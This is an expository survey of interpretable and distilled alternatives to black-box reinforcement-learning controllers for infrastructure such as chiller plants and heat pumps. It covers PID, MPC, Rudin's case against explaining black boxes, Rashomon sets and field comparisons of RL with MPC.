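# Interpretable and distilled controllers as replacements for black-box control of infrastructure

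## What are infrastructure controllers, and when is one a black box?

An infrastructure controller is a device or program that takes measurements from a physical system and adjusts the equipment to keep that system within limits. Such controllers run heating and cooling plants, chemical works, power grids, traffic signals and data networks. Most are formulas or lists of rules that engineers wrote by hand and can read line by line. Over the last decade, researchers have also trained neural networks to do some of this work, mostly by reinforcement learning (RL), which improves a controller by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Engineers cannot read a trained network the way they read a rule, which has led to interest in substitutes that a person can check and that might control the plant nearly as well, such as decision trees, short equations and physics-based models.

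### The layers of a chiller plant

A plant can cool an office building by using fans to blow warm indoor air over coils of cold water. The water picks up the heat and returns to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that passes the heat to a second loop of water. Pumps drive this second loop through a cooling tower, where evaporation carries the heat into the outside air. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials of RL on two plants of this type, one on a university campus and one serving a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

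Such a plant has two layers of control. The lower layer consists of fast loops that each hold one quantity at a target, called the setpoint. For example, a chiller's controller adjusts its compressor until the water leaving the chiller reaches the target temperature, and a pump's controller does the same for flow. The upper layer, called supervisory control, chooses the setpoints and decides which machines run. In most chiller plants, this layer is a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations, which engineers write from experience and basic physics.

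The upper layer is harder to get right because reducing one machine's energy use can increase another's. Supplying colder water from the tower takes more fan power but reduces compressor power, and the best balance shifts with the weather, the cooling load and the number of machines running. The rules that Luo and colleagues used for comparison kept the tower water setpoint fixed.

The same division appears in other equipment and industries. In *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark of simulated buildings, a feedback law moves the air damper in each room, while a separate rule adjusts the temperature of the air supply according to total cooling demand. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists four tiers in a chemical plant: field devices such as valves and sensors, regulatory control of single variables, advanced control of whole process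 units, and production control. The tiers differ mostly in speed. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes an economic optimiser that sends a setpoint to a supervisory controller, which then sends commands to a regulatory layer that acts within seconds.

Control in practice is often simpler than these diagrams suggest. Sigurd Skogestad's lecture slides *Supervisory control* say that plants rarely use real-time economic optimisation, that model-based control outside petrochemicals and refining is much less common than engineers expected around 1990, and that manual control is still common. So a network that takes over supervisory control will often replace a list of rules or a human operator, and seldom a sophisticated optimiser.

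Supervisory control is also where researchers usually propose learned policies. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) draw on experience with wind and gas turbines at Siemens. They write that expert-designed controllers guarantee safety and stability at the low level, whereas the high level tends to run on default strategies and personal experience, and they see room for learning at the high level. Luo and colleagues' system likewise sends setpoints to the existing loops. The building operator has to flip a switch before the plant accepts the setpoints, and control reverts to the old rules if the system breaks a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or finds no permissible action.

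There are exceptions. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, finds RL in four positions: tuning an existing low-level loop, replacing that loop, working alongside a model-based optimiser, and generating setpoints and schedules at a higher level. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the process industries, many RL methods at the bottom layer augment the standard feedback controller rather than replace it.

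### Feedback by formula: PID

That standard controller is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller*, cite a figure of over 95 percent of control loops in process control. At time step $k$ the controller computes the error $e(k)$, the gap between the measurement and the setpoint, and sends the equipment the command

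$$u(k) = K_p\left(e(k) + \frac{1}{\tau_i}\sum_{j=0}^{k} e(j)\,\Delta t + \tau_d\,\frac{e(k)-e(k-1)}{\Delta t}\right)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The three terms in the bracket respond to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. An engineer tunes the three constants $K_p$, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_d$.

An example with invented numbers shows how little arithmetic this takes. Suppose water leaves the chiller at 46°F and the setpoint is 44°F, so the error is 2 degrees. If the accumulated error is 4 degree-minutes and $\tau_i$ is 2 minutes, the second term is 2. If the error is shrinking by one degree a minute and $\tau_d$ is 1 minute, the third term is −1. The terms in the bracket add up to 3, and if $K_p$ is 20 percent of compressor capacity per degree, the command is 60 percent.

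PID theory assumes that the plant responds linearly, and the PID formula contains no limits on temperature or pressure, so engineers can respect such limits only indirectly, through tuning. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) gives both weaknesses as reasons why chemical engineers turn to optimisation.

### Feedback by optimisation: MPC

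Model predictive control (MPC) starts from a model of the plant, a function $f$ that predicts the next state $x_{k+1}$ from the present state $x_k$ and a control input $u_k$. At every step the controller solves a planning problem over the next $N$ steps. In a slightly simplified form of the statement that Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, give, the problem is

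$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + \bar V(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = s,\qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\qquad h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0$$

For the office building, $s$ holds the current measurements, $u_k$ holds the setpoints, and $\ell$ is the energy the plant uses in one step. The function $h$ encodes limits, such as keeping the supply water below 45°F, and $\bar V$ estimates the energy the plant will use after the plan ends.

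The solution is a sequence of setpoints, but the controller applies only the first. It then measures the plant and solves the problem again from the new state, so the planning window moves forward in time. Engineers call this a receding horizon. The model is never quite right, so the controller uses each new measurement to correct some of the drift.

Unlike PID, MPC accounts for limits and plans ahead, but someone has to supply the model $f$. Luo and colleagues point out that developing a physics model of a commercial building takes substantial effort, which is hard to justify for an older building unless it is already due for a major equipment upgrade.

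### What deep reinforcement learning does differently

RL describes the same task in its own vocabulary. The state is what the controller observes and the action is what it sets. The reward is a number that scores each step, and the return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. In Luo and colleagues' trials, the state was 50 sensor readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on. The action was 12 numbers, including the water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F), the flow of the condenser pumps and the number of towers in use. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in five minutes.

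MPC computes a plan for the current state and discards it a few minutes later. RL does most of its computing in advance and produces a function that covers all states. It can learn this function from recorded or simulated experience, without a physics model of the building. In deep RL, a neural network represents the policy or the values from which the policy is derived. In the simplest arrangement, the network maps the state directly to an action.

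Every five minutes, Luo and colleagues' program generated about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied the fixed limits. Ten neural networks predicted, for each candidate, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the outcome for 24 further constraints. The program discarded candidates that seemed likely to break a constraint, marked down those for which the networks' predictions differed, and usually sent the best remaining candidate to the plant. In 5 percent of cases it tried a promising but uncertain action instead, to gather data. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The system cut energy use by about 9 and 13 percent at the two sites.

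Searching over predicted consequences is much like MPC with a learned model, and there is no sharp boundary between the two methods. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) trains an RL agent for four chillers at an Australian university. The agent plans with 24-hour predictions and executes only the first action, as MPC does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials by Luo and colleagues as RL in commercial cooling, but does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling without a public primary source establishing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control.

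### Two senses of "black box"

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that interpretable models should replace black boxes wherever the stakes are high. Rudin uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend, and also for a proprietary model that outsiders may not inspect.

Secrecy and complexity don't always occur together. The engineers who trained the ten networks in the cooling trials can print out every weight, yet the networks are opaque even to them. A vendor's locked box with a twenty-line setpoint table inside is secret but simple. Rudin thinks that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, is also of this type. Disclosure would be enough to explain the vendor's table, but not the networks. A building owner who obtained their weights would learn which sensors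 they use and how the layers connect, but still could not say why the plant runs two chillers tonight. Secrecy can also lead to complexity. Rudin observes that competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very sparse proprietary model, which gives its owner a reason to complicate it.

Interpretable substitutes address complexity. They do nothing about secrecy unless the vendor also publishes them.

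### Simulatability and post-hoc explanation

The most usable test of whether a controller is "too complicated to comprehend" comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. The PID example above passes because a person can do the arithmetic by hand. The cooling system of Luo and colleagues fails by a wide margin because it runs ten networks on 100,000 candidates, or a million network evaluations, for each decision. MPC is harder to classify because an engineer can explain each line of the planning problem, a property Lipton calls decomposability, but no one solves the problem by hand.

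Whether a controller is a black box depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and suggests that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 leaves, yet it reaches any one action after ten comparisons, so a person can quickly retrace a single decision without understanding the tree as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its models small by limiting the depth of trees and searching for short formulas.

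Lipton wrote about predictive models and set RL aside, so his definition should be applied to controllers with care. A controller's action changes the plant, and the changed plant supplies the next input. A person can use the PID formula to calculate the command at 2 p.m., but would also need to know how the chiller behaves to predict whether the water temperature will settle or oscillate until 5 p.m.

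Unlike simulatability, post-hoc explanation gives information about a trained model without necessarily showing how the model works. Luo and colleagues relied on it heavily. They took a recorded state with the chillers set to 42°F, moved the setpoint by half a degree, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as cooling experts expected. Early versions of the model failed this check badly. Their predictions hardly depended on the action, because the old control rules had repeated the same few actions throughout the training data. Ordinary measures of prediction error had not revealed this fault.

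In another case, the system set chillers to 47°F although the supply water had a limit of 45°F. Analysis showed that the chillers' own sensors read two degrees higher than the main supply sensor, so the setpoint delivered water at exactly the 45°F limit. The engineers learned this useful fact without being able to follow the networks' arithmetic. But such tests cover only the relationships that somebody thought to test, a few dozen in this project.

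### Four kinds of substitute

Some controllers are readable from the start because the designer fixes a form that people can follow, such as a linear law, a small tree or a short equation, and the computer searches only among controllers of that form. Hein and colleagues evolve equations directly against a learned model of the plant. But the readable form has to cover the whole controller. Ma and Zhang keep the PID formula but use a neural network to reset its three constants as the plant runs, so an engineer can check the formula and still not know how the network computed the current constants.

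A second route is distillation. The engineer trains an opaque teacher, records what it does in many states, and fits a student policy to imitate it. If the student is a decision tree with thirty leaves, the building operator gets thirty IF-THEN rules. Distillation does not guarantee a readable controller, because the student can also be a neural network. Reiter and colleagues devote part of their survey to work that uses MPC as the expert for training an RL agent. When that agent is a neural network, engineers can read the original planning problem but not the function trained to imitate its solutions.

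With a physics-based model, engineers can read the description of the plant. For the chiller, it consists of equations for heat flow, pump power and compressor efficiency, with coefficients that an engineer can compare against a data sheet. An MPC optimiser uses these equations to pick setpoints. People check the model and the limits, and trust the optimiser to pick the setpoints.

The remaining option keeps a classical controller in charge and adds a bounded learned correction, also known as a residual policy:

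$$u = u_{\text{classical}}(s) + \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta(s),\,-b,\,b\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the output of a neural network, and the clip function limits it to between $-b$ and $b$. If the old rules give a setpoint of 44°F and $b$ is 1°F, the chiller receives a setpoint between 43 and 45°F whatever the network computes. The network is still opaque, but an operator can read off the range of possible setpoints. Judging whether everything in that range is safe requires knowing the plant.

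## Why replace a black box instead of explaining it?

To avoid the work of building a readable controller, an operator could keep the neural network and add software that explains its decisions. Rudin argues against this when the stakes are high, because explanations are unreliable and a readable model can often predict just as well. Most of her examples come from courts, hospitals and lenders, where somebody acts on a model's prediction about a person, so her argument may not fully apply to controllers.

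### Why explanations are sometimes wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the behaviour of the first. Suppose a small decision tree explains a neural network that sets chiller temperatures. If the tree gave the same answer as the network in every possible state, the engineer could run the tree and discard the network. So if the engineer still needs the network, the tree must differ from it somewhere. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the original model 90 percent of the time. For a controller that acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day, about 29 explanations a day would be wrong. The operator could detect these by comparing the two models' outputs, but would then have no explanation for the network's decisions in those cases.

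Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the reoffending tool, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. An explanation of a chiller controller could fail in the same way. The tree might test the outdoor temperature while the network responds to the time of day, and the two would agree as long as afternoons were warm but differ on a cold one.

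Other explanations contain too little detail to be wrong. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the map for the answer "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

She objects less to methods that are presented only as summaries of predictions, which is what she would rather call the many so-called explanations that report how predictions vary with the inputs. The half-degree setpoint tests in the cooling trials are one example. They found real faults, and nobody had to believe that they described how the networks worked.

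### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

People put up with unreliable explanations because they expect a readable model to perform worse. Rudin calls this trade-off between readability and performance a myth. She criticises a well-known chart of it from DARPA, the American defence research agency, for having no units on its axes and no data behind it. She limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences, where she says there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones.

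COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of IF-THEN rules, produced three rules based on age, sex and past offences, with error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The short list is also harder to misapply because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

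*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods for predicting loan defaults from 23 features of the applicants. An eight-layer neural network is 72.2 percent accurate, and a readable model that adds up small scores is 73.8 percent accurate. Results vary by about two points between test samples, so the two are effectively tied. A decision tree with seven leaves reaches about 72 percent. The credit-scoring company FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the competition's organisers had not expected a readable model to do as well as a black box.

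Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could correct. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse models. Rudin gives no figure for the improvement, and no parallel team used black boxes, so this case is suggestive at most.

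These two claims lead Rudin to a possible legal rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both versions allow a black box that no interpretable model can match, although Rudin writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needs one. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further, saying one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues are more careful, exempting models that are always right, tasks where nobody needs a reason, and cases where building an interpretable model is impractical.

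### The Rashomon set

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect", after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of a crime, for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set makes this precise. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, $\hat L(f)$ the error of model $f$ on the training data, and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest error. The set is

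$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

With $\theta = 0.01$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in the class that belong to this set.

The argument is that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Distance here measures how much two models' outputs differ. If every complex model has a simple model within distance $\delta$ of it, then every ball of radius $\delta$ inside the Rashomon set contains at least one simple model. The set therefore has at least as many accurate simple models as the number of non-overlapping balls that fit inside it. If the set is too small for even one ball, it may not contain a simple model.

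Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, analyze an artificial case in which the class of simple models is a random sample from 100,000 models. If 1 percent are near-optimal, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99 percent probability, that the best simple model comes close to the best model overall. If only 0.1 percent are near-optimal, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. Real classes of simple models are not random samples, so these numbers only illustrate the idea.

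The theory assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution and that the error measure is smooth, so a small change in a model's outputs changes its error only a little. It also requires a class of simple models that closely approximates every complex one. The set must also be large on the true distribution, which nobody can observe. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking this indirectly by running several standard methods and seeing whether they perform alike. If they do, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

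A set of many near-identical models is not large in the relevant sense, because they all fit in the same ball. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often left fewer near-optimal networks than varying the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more often in their predictions. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to their variety, which the ball argument requires.

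Noisy outcomes can make the set of near-optimal models large, according to Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. For example, two people with identical records may behave differently after release. A complicated model fits the random variation in a noisy training sample and then does badly on new data. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models is near-optimal. The paper shows that simpler classes have this larger share in 19 data sets, and proves it for decision trees under certain assumptions. The set can also be large when there is little noise. Almost any method can classify the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, for instance, because the classes are far apart.

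Rashomon sets can also be tiny. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give the example of labels that a complicated function generates without noise. They add that a simple model generally loses accuracy when it has to approximate a model chosen in advance.

The labels used in distillation usually contain no noise, because a typical teacher network gives the same action every time it sees the same state. The Rashomon argument therefore supports searching for a readable controller that earns a high return, as Hein and colleagues do with equations, more than it supports copying a network. A poor copy may still be a good controller if it differs from the teacher only in states where the choice of action hardly matters, but the theory does not guarantee this.

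### Rashomon sets of policies

Researchers have only recently extended these ideas to sequential decisions. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs before running out of fuel. They then compared the networks' behaviour exactly, using a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach. They found that 82 networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs, although the inputs ranked differently in importance for many of them.

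Five of these networks were tested on a lengthened task. With seven jobs, one always succeeded, another succeeded 94 percent of the time, a third 18 percent, and the other two never. No test on the original task could have revealed these differences. But the experiment does not show that a simple policy exists, because all five are neural networks and the definition requires identical behaviour, whereas Rudin's argument needs only similar performance.

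Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, use a definition closer to the original. Their set contains every policy $\pi$ whose expected return $V^\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$V^\star - V^\pi \le \varepsilon$$

In one constructed task, a random event sends the system down one of $M$ branches. Each of $M$ policies takes an unusual action on a different branch, and all of them earn the same return. An auditor examining one of these policies can ask what it would do in any single state. With 1,000 branches, the auditor needs at least 899 questions to have a 90 percent chance of identifying the policy. The unusual action doesn't lower the reward, so it matters only if the reward omits something people care about, such as wear on a compressor.

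The authors designed this task to be hard, and they stress that a large set of near-optimal policies does not by itself make auditing difficult. A few questions suffice if each answer reveals a lot about the policy. The result also applies only to auditors who are limited to asking questions. Someone who can read the policy as a list of rules would find the unusual action written next to its branch, provided the list is short enough to read.

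### Does reliability matter more than understanding?

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining how. By this standard, a long trial in which a network runs a chiller plant safely is enough evidence to justify using it.

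Rudin's examples suggest a reply. In one, a neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from a particular type of machine. The network could look very accurate until the hospital bought new equipment. The five taxi policies show the same problem more clearly, because they performed perfectly on the original task. These systems did need wider testing, as London can answer, but testers have to know which conditions to include. Someone reading a simple rule that uses the word "portable" can see the problem without having predicted it.

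In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) objects instead that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms and is usually a means to some other end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. She concludes that people should pursue that end directly, by whatever method works. Rudin agrees that there can be no all-purpose definition and wants each field to supply its own. For small models, Lipton's simulatability can serve as that definition.

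Krishnan's point that interpretability is a means to other ends is harder to answer. Operators want a controller that stays within limits, that they can repair after a fault, and that they can safely override. A hard limit on the setpoint serves the first aim without making the network readable. Interpretability therefore has to be judged against other safeguards by its results, and it looks strongest where somebody must find out why a controller misbehaved.

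### The cost of a readable model, and where accuracy suffers

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work. Her method for finding a good rule list or tree is to solve

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \left(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} \;+\; \lambda\times\text{size}(f)\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the model adds a rule only if doing so reduces error by at least one percentage point. This optimization problem is computationally hard in the worst case, whereas engineers can train a neural network with gradient descent. Someone with domain knowledge also has to decide what counts as readable, and many organisations have no such person.

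Her reply is that in high-stakes work, analysts and computers cost less than a flawed model. The computing has also become faster. CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute, and a newer algorithm found the seven-leaf loan tree in 8.1 seconds. Finding every good tree, so that an expert can choose among them, takes far more time and memory. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) still describes these requirements as immense, and offers an approximation that recovers almost the whole set with a small fraction of the resources. All of these algorithms score a model against a fixed table of known answers. To score a controller, an engineer has to run it on a plant or a simulator, so a search through thousands of candidates will usually require more time and resources. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on the harm a flaw would cause, and the answer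 may differ between an office chiller and a power grid.

Simple models do lose accuracy in some domains. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, where the raw inputs are pixels. She points to networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and that perform about as well as the networks they came from. But nobody could work through such a network by hand. Rudin and Carlson's "pretty much always" relies on this broader sense of "interpretable", so it does not establish that a simulatable model would be as accurate. For controllers, the type of input probably matters a great deal. The chiller plants in the cooling trials supplied sensor readings with a physical meaning, while a traffic controller that works from camera images would have to interpret pixels, where simple models lose accuracy.

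A measured loss can also be misleading. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report that CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds trees one split at a time, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set. Poor results from a CART tree may therefore reflect a weakness of the algorithm, and a better tree of the same size may exist.

### What changes when the model is a controller

The New York project is the closest of Rudin's cases to infrastructure, but its models predicted failures and did not operate the grid. A controller's actions determine much of the data it receives next. Suppose a tree sets the tower water slightly too warm. The compressor works harder, the plant moves into states that the old controller rarely produced, and the tree then has to act in those states. Feedback may correct the error, or errors may build up. Rudin and Carlson say that real data almost never meet the independence assumption,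 but that models typically still work if conditions stay close to those in training. A new controller may not keep conditions that close, so a tree that matches 99 percent of a network's actions could have almost the same return or a much worse one.

Simulation, however, helps London's case considerably, because it allows far more testing before anyone relies on the system. An engineer can run a controller through a thousand simulated summers, which a court cannot do with a decision to release a defendant. The testing is still only as good as the simulator and the choice of conditions, and the hidden-branch result shows that even extensive testing could miss some rare actions.

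Part of Rudin's case depends on institutions owing people, such as defendants and loan applicants, the true reason for a decision about them. This applies to some controllers, such as one that decides which district loses power first in a shortage, but for most plants the remaining reasons are practical. Rudin observes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that a judge could see this at once if the model were public. Similarly, an operator may know that a technician is working on a pump when no sensor reports it. With a readable controller, the operator can check whether any rule accounts for maintenance and step in if none does.

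Rudin's point about explanations applies equally to controllers as long as the network controls the plant. If a tree replaces the network, the problem disappears, because the tree determines the actions and is therefore an exact description of the controller. Where the tree's actions differ from the network's, the plant runs differently, and engineers can measure the effect on energy use, comfort or safety.

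Whether an interpretable controller can be as accurate as a black box has to be tested plant by plant. Having named sensors as inputs helps simple models. Continuous actions make the task harder, since a controller may have to choose a dozen setpoints at once, while a recidivism model makes one yes-or-no prediction. Noise is also a weaker reason to expect a simple model to do well, because much of what a plant does next follows from physics, even though weather and occupancy are uncertain. But if several water temperatures lead to nearly the same energy bill, many policies will have nearly the same return, and a simple one may be among them.

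Rudin's proposed rule is still sound, but it applies only after someone has compared the black box with a readable model. In one respect, this comparison is easier in control than in the courts. COMPAS was already in wide use when researchers built a readable alternative, whereas most plants already run on PID loops and written rules, so a readable controller is available from the start. Those proposing a neural network must then show that it does better.

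## How much does deep reinforcement learning gain over classical control?

Replacing a neural network with a readable controller can lose at most what the network gained over the existing controls. Suppose a network cuts a plant's energy use by 10 percent compared with the existing rules. If a decision tree replacing it saves 8 percent, the owner loses two percentage points of savings. But if model predictive control (MPC) with a small physics model also saves 10 percent, the network had no advantage over readable control. The most useful experiments therefore run RL and a classical controller on the same plant, but few researchers have done this outside a simulator.

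### A trial in an occupied house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran one MPC controller and one RL controller for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. An electric heat pump heats the house using outdoor air, with a much less efficient electric heater as backup. The researchers knew of only 43 days in total of earlier peer-reviewed field tests of RL in homes.

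Both controllers were supervisory. Every hour they planned 24 hours ahead and sent the thermostat a setpoint, and the manufacturer's own controls ran the equipment. The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C for the rest of the day. After discarding days with gaps or faults, the researchers had 23 days of MPC, 23 days of RL and 65 days of a baseline with a constant setpoint. The weather differed between the three sets of days, so they fitted a straight line to each:

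$$E \approx \beta\,(T_{\text{out}} - 9.8)$$

Here $E$ is the electricity used in a day and $T_{\text{out}}$ is the day's average outdoor temperature in °C. The slope $\beta$ was −5.25 kWh per degree for the baseline, −4.29 for MPC and −4.14 for RL. On a day averaging 0°C, the lines give about 51 kWh for the baseline, 42 for MPC and 41 for RL. The estimated saving is 18.1 percent for MPC (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9) and 20.9 percent for RL (2.6 to 38.3).

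Neither interval includes zero, so both controllers probably saved energy. But each estimate lies well inside the other controller's interval, which suggests that the data cannot rank them. Because intervals can overlap slightly even when there is a real difference, Mulayim and colleagues tested the difference directly. RL's estimated savings were 2.8 points higher, with an interval from 25 points higher to 20 points lower. If the controllers were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 80 percent of the time. Twenty-three days per controller is therefore too little data to show either that one is better or that the two are equal.

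Part of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. The indoor temperature averaged 19.9°C in the baseline, 19.1°C under MPC and 18.3°C under RL, while the occupants' schedule averaged 19.5°C. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. MPC then saved more than RL, 11.3 percent against 8.0 percent, reversing the earlier order, but the gap is again small enough to be due to chance.

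Occupants reported discomfort three times during the RL month. The first report came on the second day, when the house grew cold before the controller had adapted. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18°C, as scheduled. A standard comfort formula predicts that 13.5 percent of people would be dissatisfied with the temperatures under RL, compared with 9.9 percent under MPC and 7.3 percent in the baseline. Practitioners usually accept up to 10 percent. The MPC trial took place in early 2023 and the RL trial in early 2025, so any change in how the household lived could have affected the comparison.

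This RL controller was not a deep network. Both controllers planned with the same simple physics model of the house:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_m - T}{R_m} + \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T}{R_{\text{out}}} + \dot Q_{\text{heating}} + \dot Q_{\text{other}}$$

$T$ is the indoor air temperature and $T_m$ is the temperature of the building's heavy materials. $R_m$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are the resistances to heat flowing into the air from those materials and from outdoors, and $C$ is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The last term is the heat from sunshine, people and appliances. For MPC, an engineer fitted the four constants step by step and then kept them fixed, while a separate statistical model predicted the last term. The RL controller learned six physical constants and three cost weights from recorded data, and normally updated them every midnight.

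An engineer can print these nine numbers and check them against common sense, and some were clearly wrong. RL estimated that the building's heavy materials were at about 26°C, although the house was never meant to be warmer than 20°C. It also estimated a negative effective area for solar heating, so in the model, sunshine cooled the house. The controller saved energy anyway, which Mulayim and colleagues attribute to the physical structure limiting how badly the model could perform. The trial therefore compares two ways of fitting one small model. It supports readable control of a heat pump, but provides little evidence about how a deep network would have performed.

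The practical difference between MPC and RL was in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing the system in another house would take nine engineer-days for MPC and six for RL. Both need four days for sensors and connections, and the rest is fitting and tuning. The first MPC installation took about 190 student-days, but about 150 of those went into infrastructure that the RL project then reused. RL took about 45 days to develop, and it lost about seven days of operation to five communication or measurement failures. The researchers put one engineer-day at over $1,000, which equals several years of energy savings in a typical home. For a homeowner, three days of labour therefore matter far more than a three-point difference in energy use.

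### Other direct comparisons

Mulayim and colleagues also summarise a comparison of controllers in a commercial-building testbed. A predictive controller with a model learned from data saved over 50 percent of energy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used deep RL algorithm, saved 48 percent. The predictive controller's result was sensitive to the structure of its model. It also needed the most computing while it ran, whereas RL needed the most training beforehand. Many failures in both came from communication errors and had little to do with the algorithms.

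Most other comparisons use simulators. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Rohrer, Frison and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks to run a heat pump with underfloor heating in two simulated houses, a poorly insulated one from 1984 and an efficient one from 2020. They used weather from 2010 to 2015 for training and six heating months of 2016 for testing. In both houses, RL used less than 1 percent more energy than MPC. In the efficient house, the network learned to heat during the warmer hours, when a heat pump is most efficient, and store the heat in the building, much as MPC did. In a second experiment with varying electricity prices, heating cost 0.32 cents per 15-minute step under RL and 0.31 under MPC.

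The MPC controller in these tests used the simulator as its model, so Rohrer and colleagues treat its result as the best achievable. Their study is good evidence that deep RL can come close to ideal control of a simple plant, but its design could not show RL doing better than MPC. In the price experiment, the network computed six months of decisions in 38 seconds, while MPC took 28 minutes. This speed would matter for a cheap controller with little computing power, but both are fast enough for a decision every 15 minutes.

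*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) compared MPC with two RL algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and SAC, on a simulated chemical reactor. MPC used a model with inaccurate reaction rates and had a total cost of 1,332. PPO averaged 1,346 and SAC 1,400, about 1 and 5 percent worse. None of the five PPO training runs beat MPC. The paper also cites a study of greenhouse climate control as evidence that MPC often works well enough with an approximate model. PC-Gym, a suite of simulated process-control problems, lets researchers make such comparisons on common tasks.

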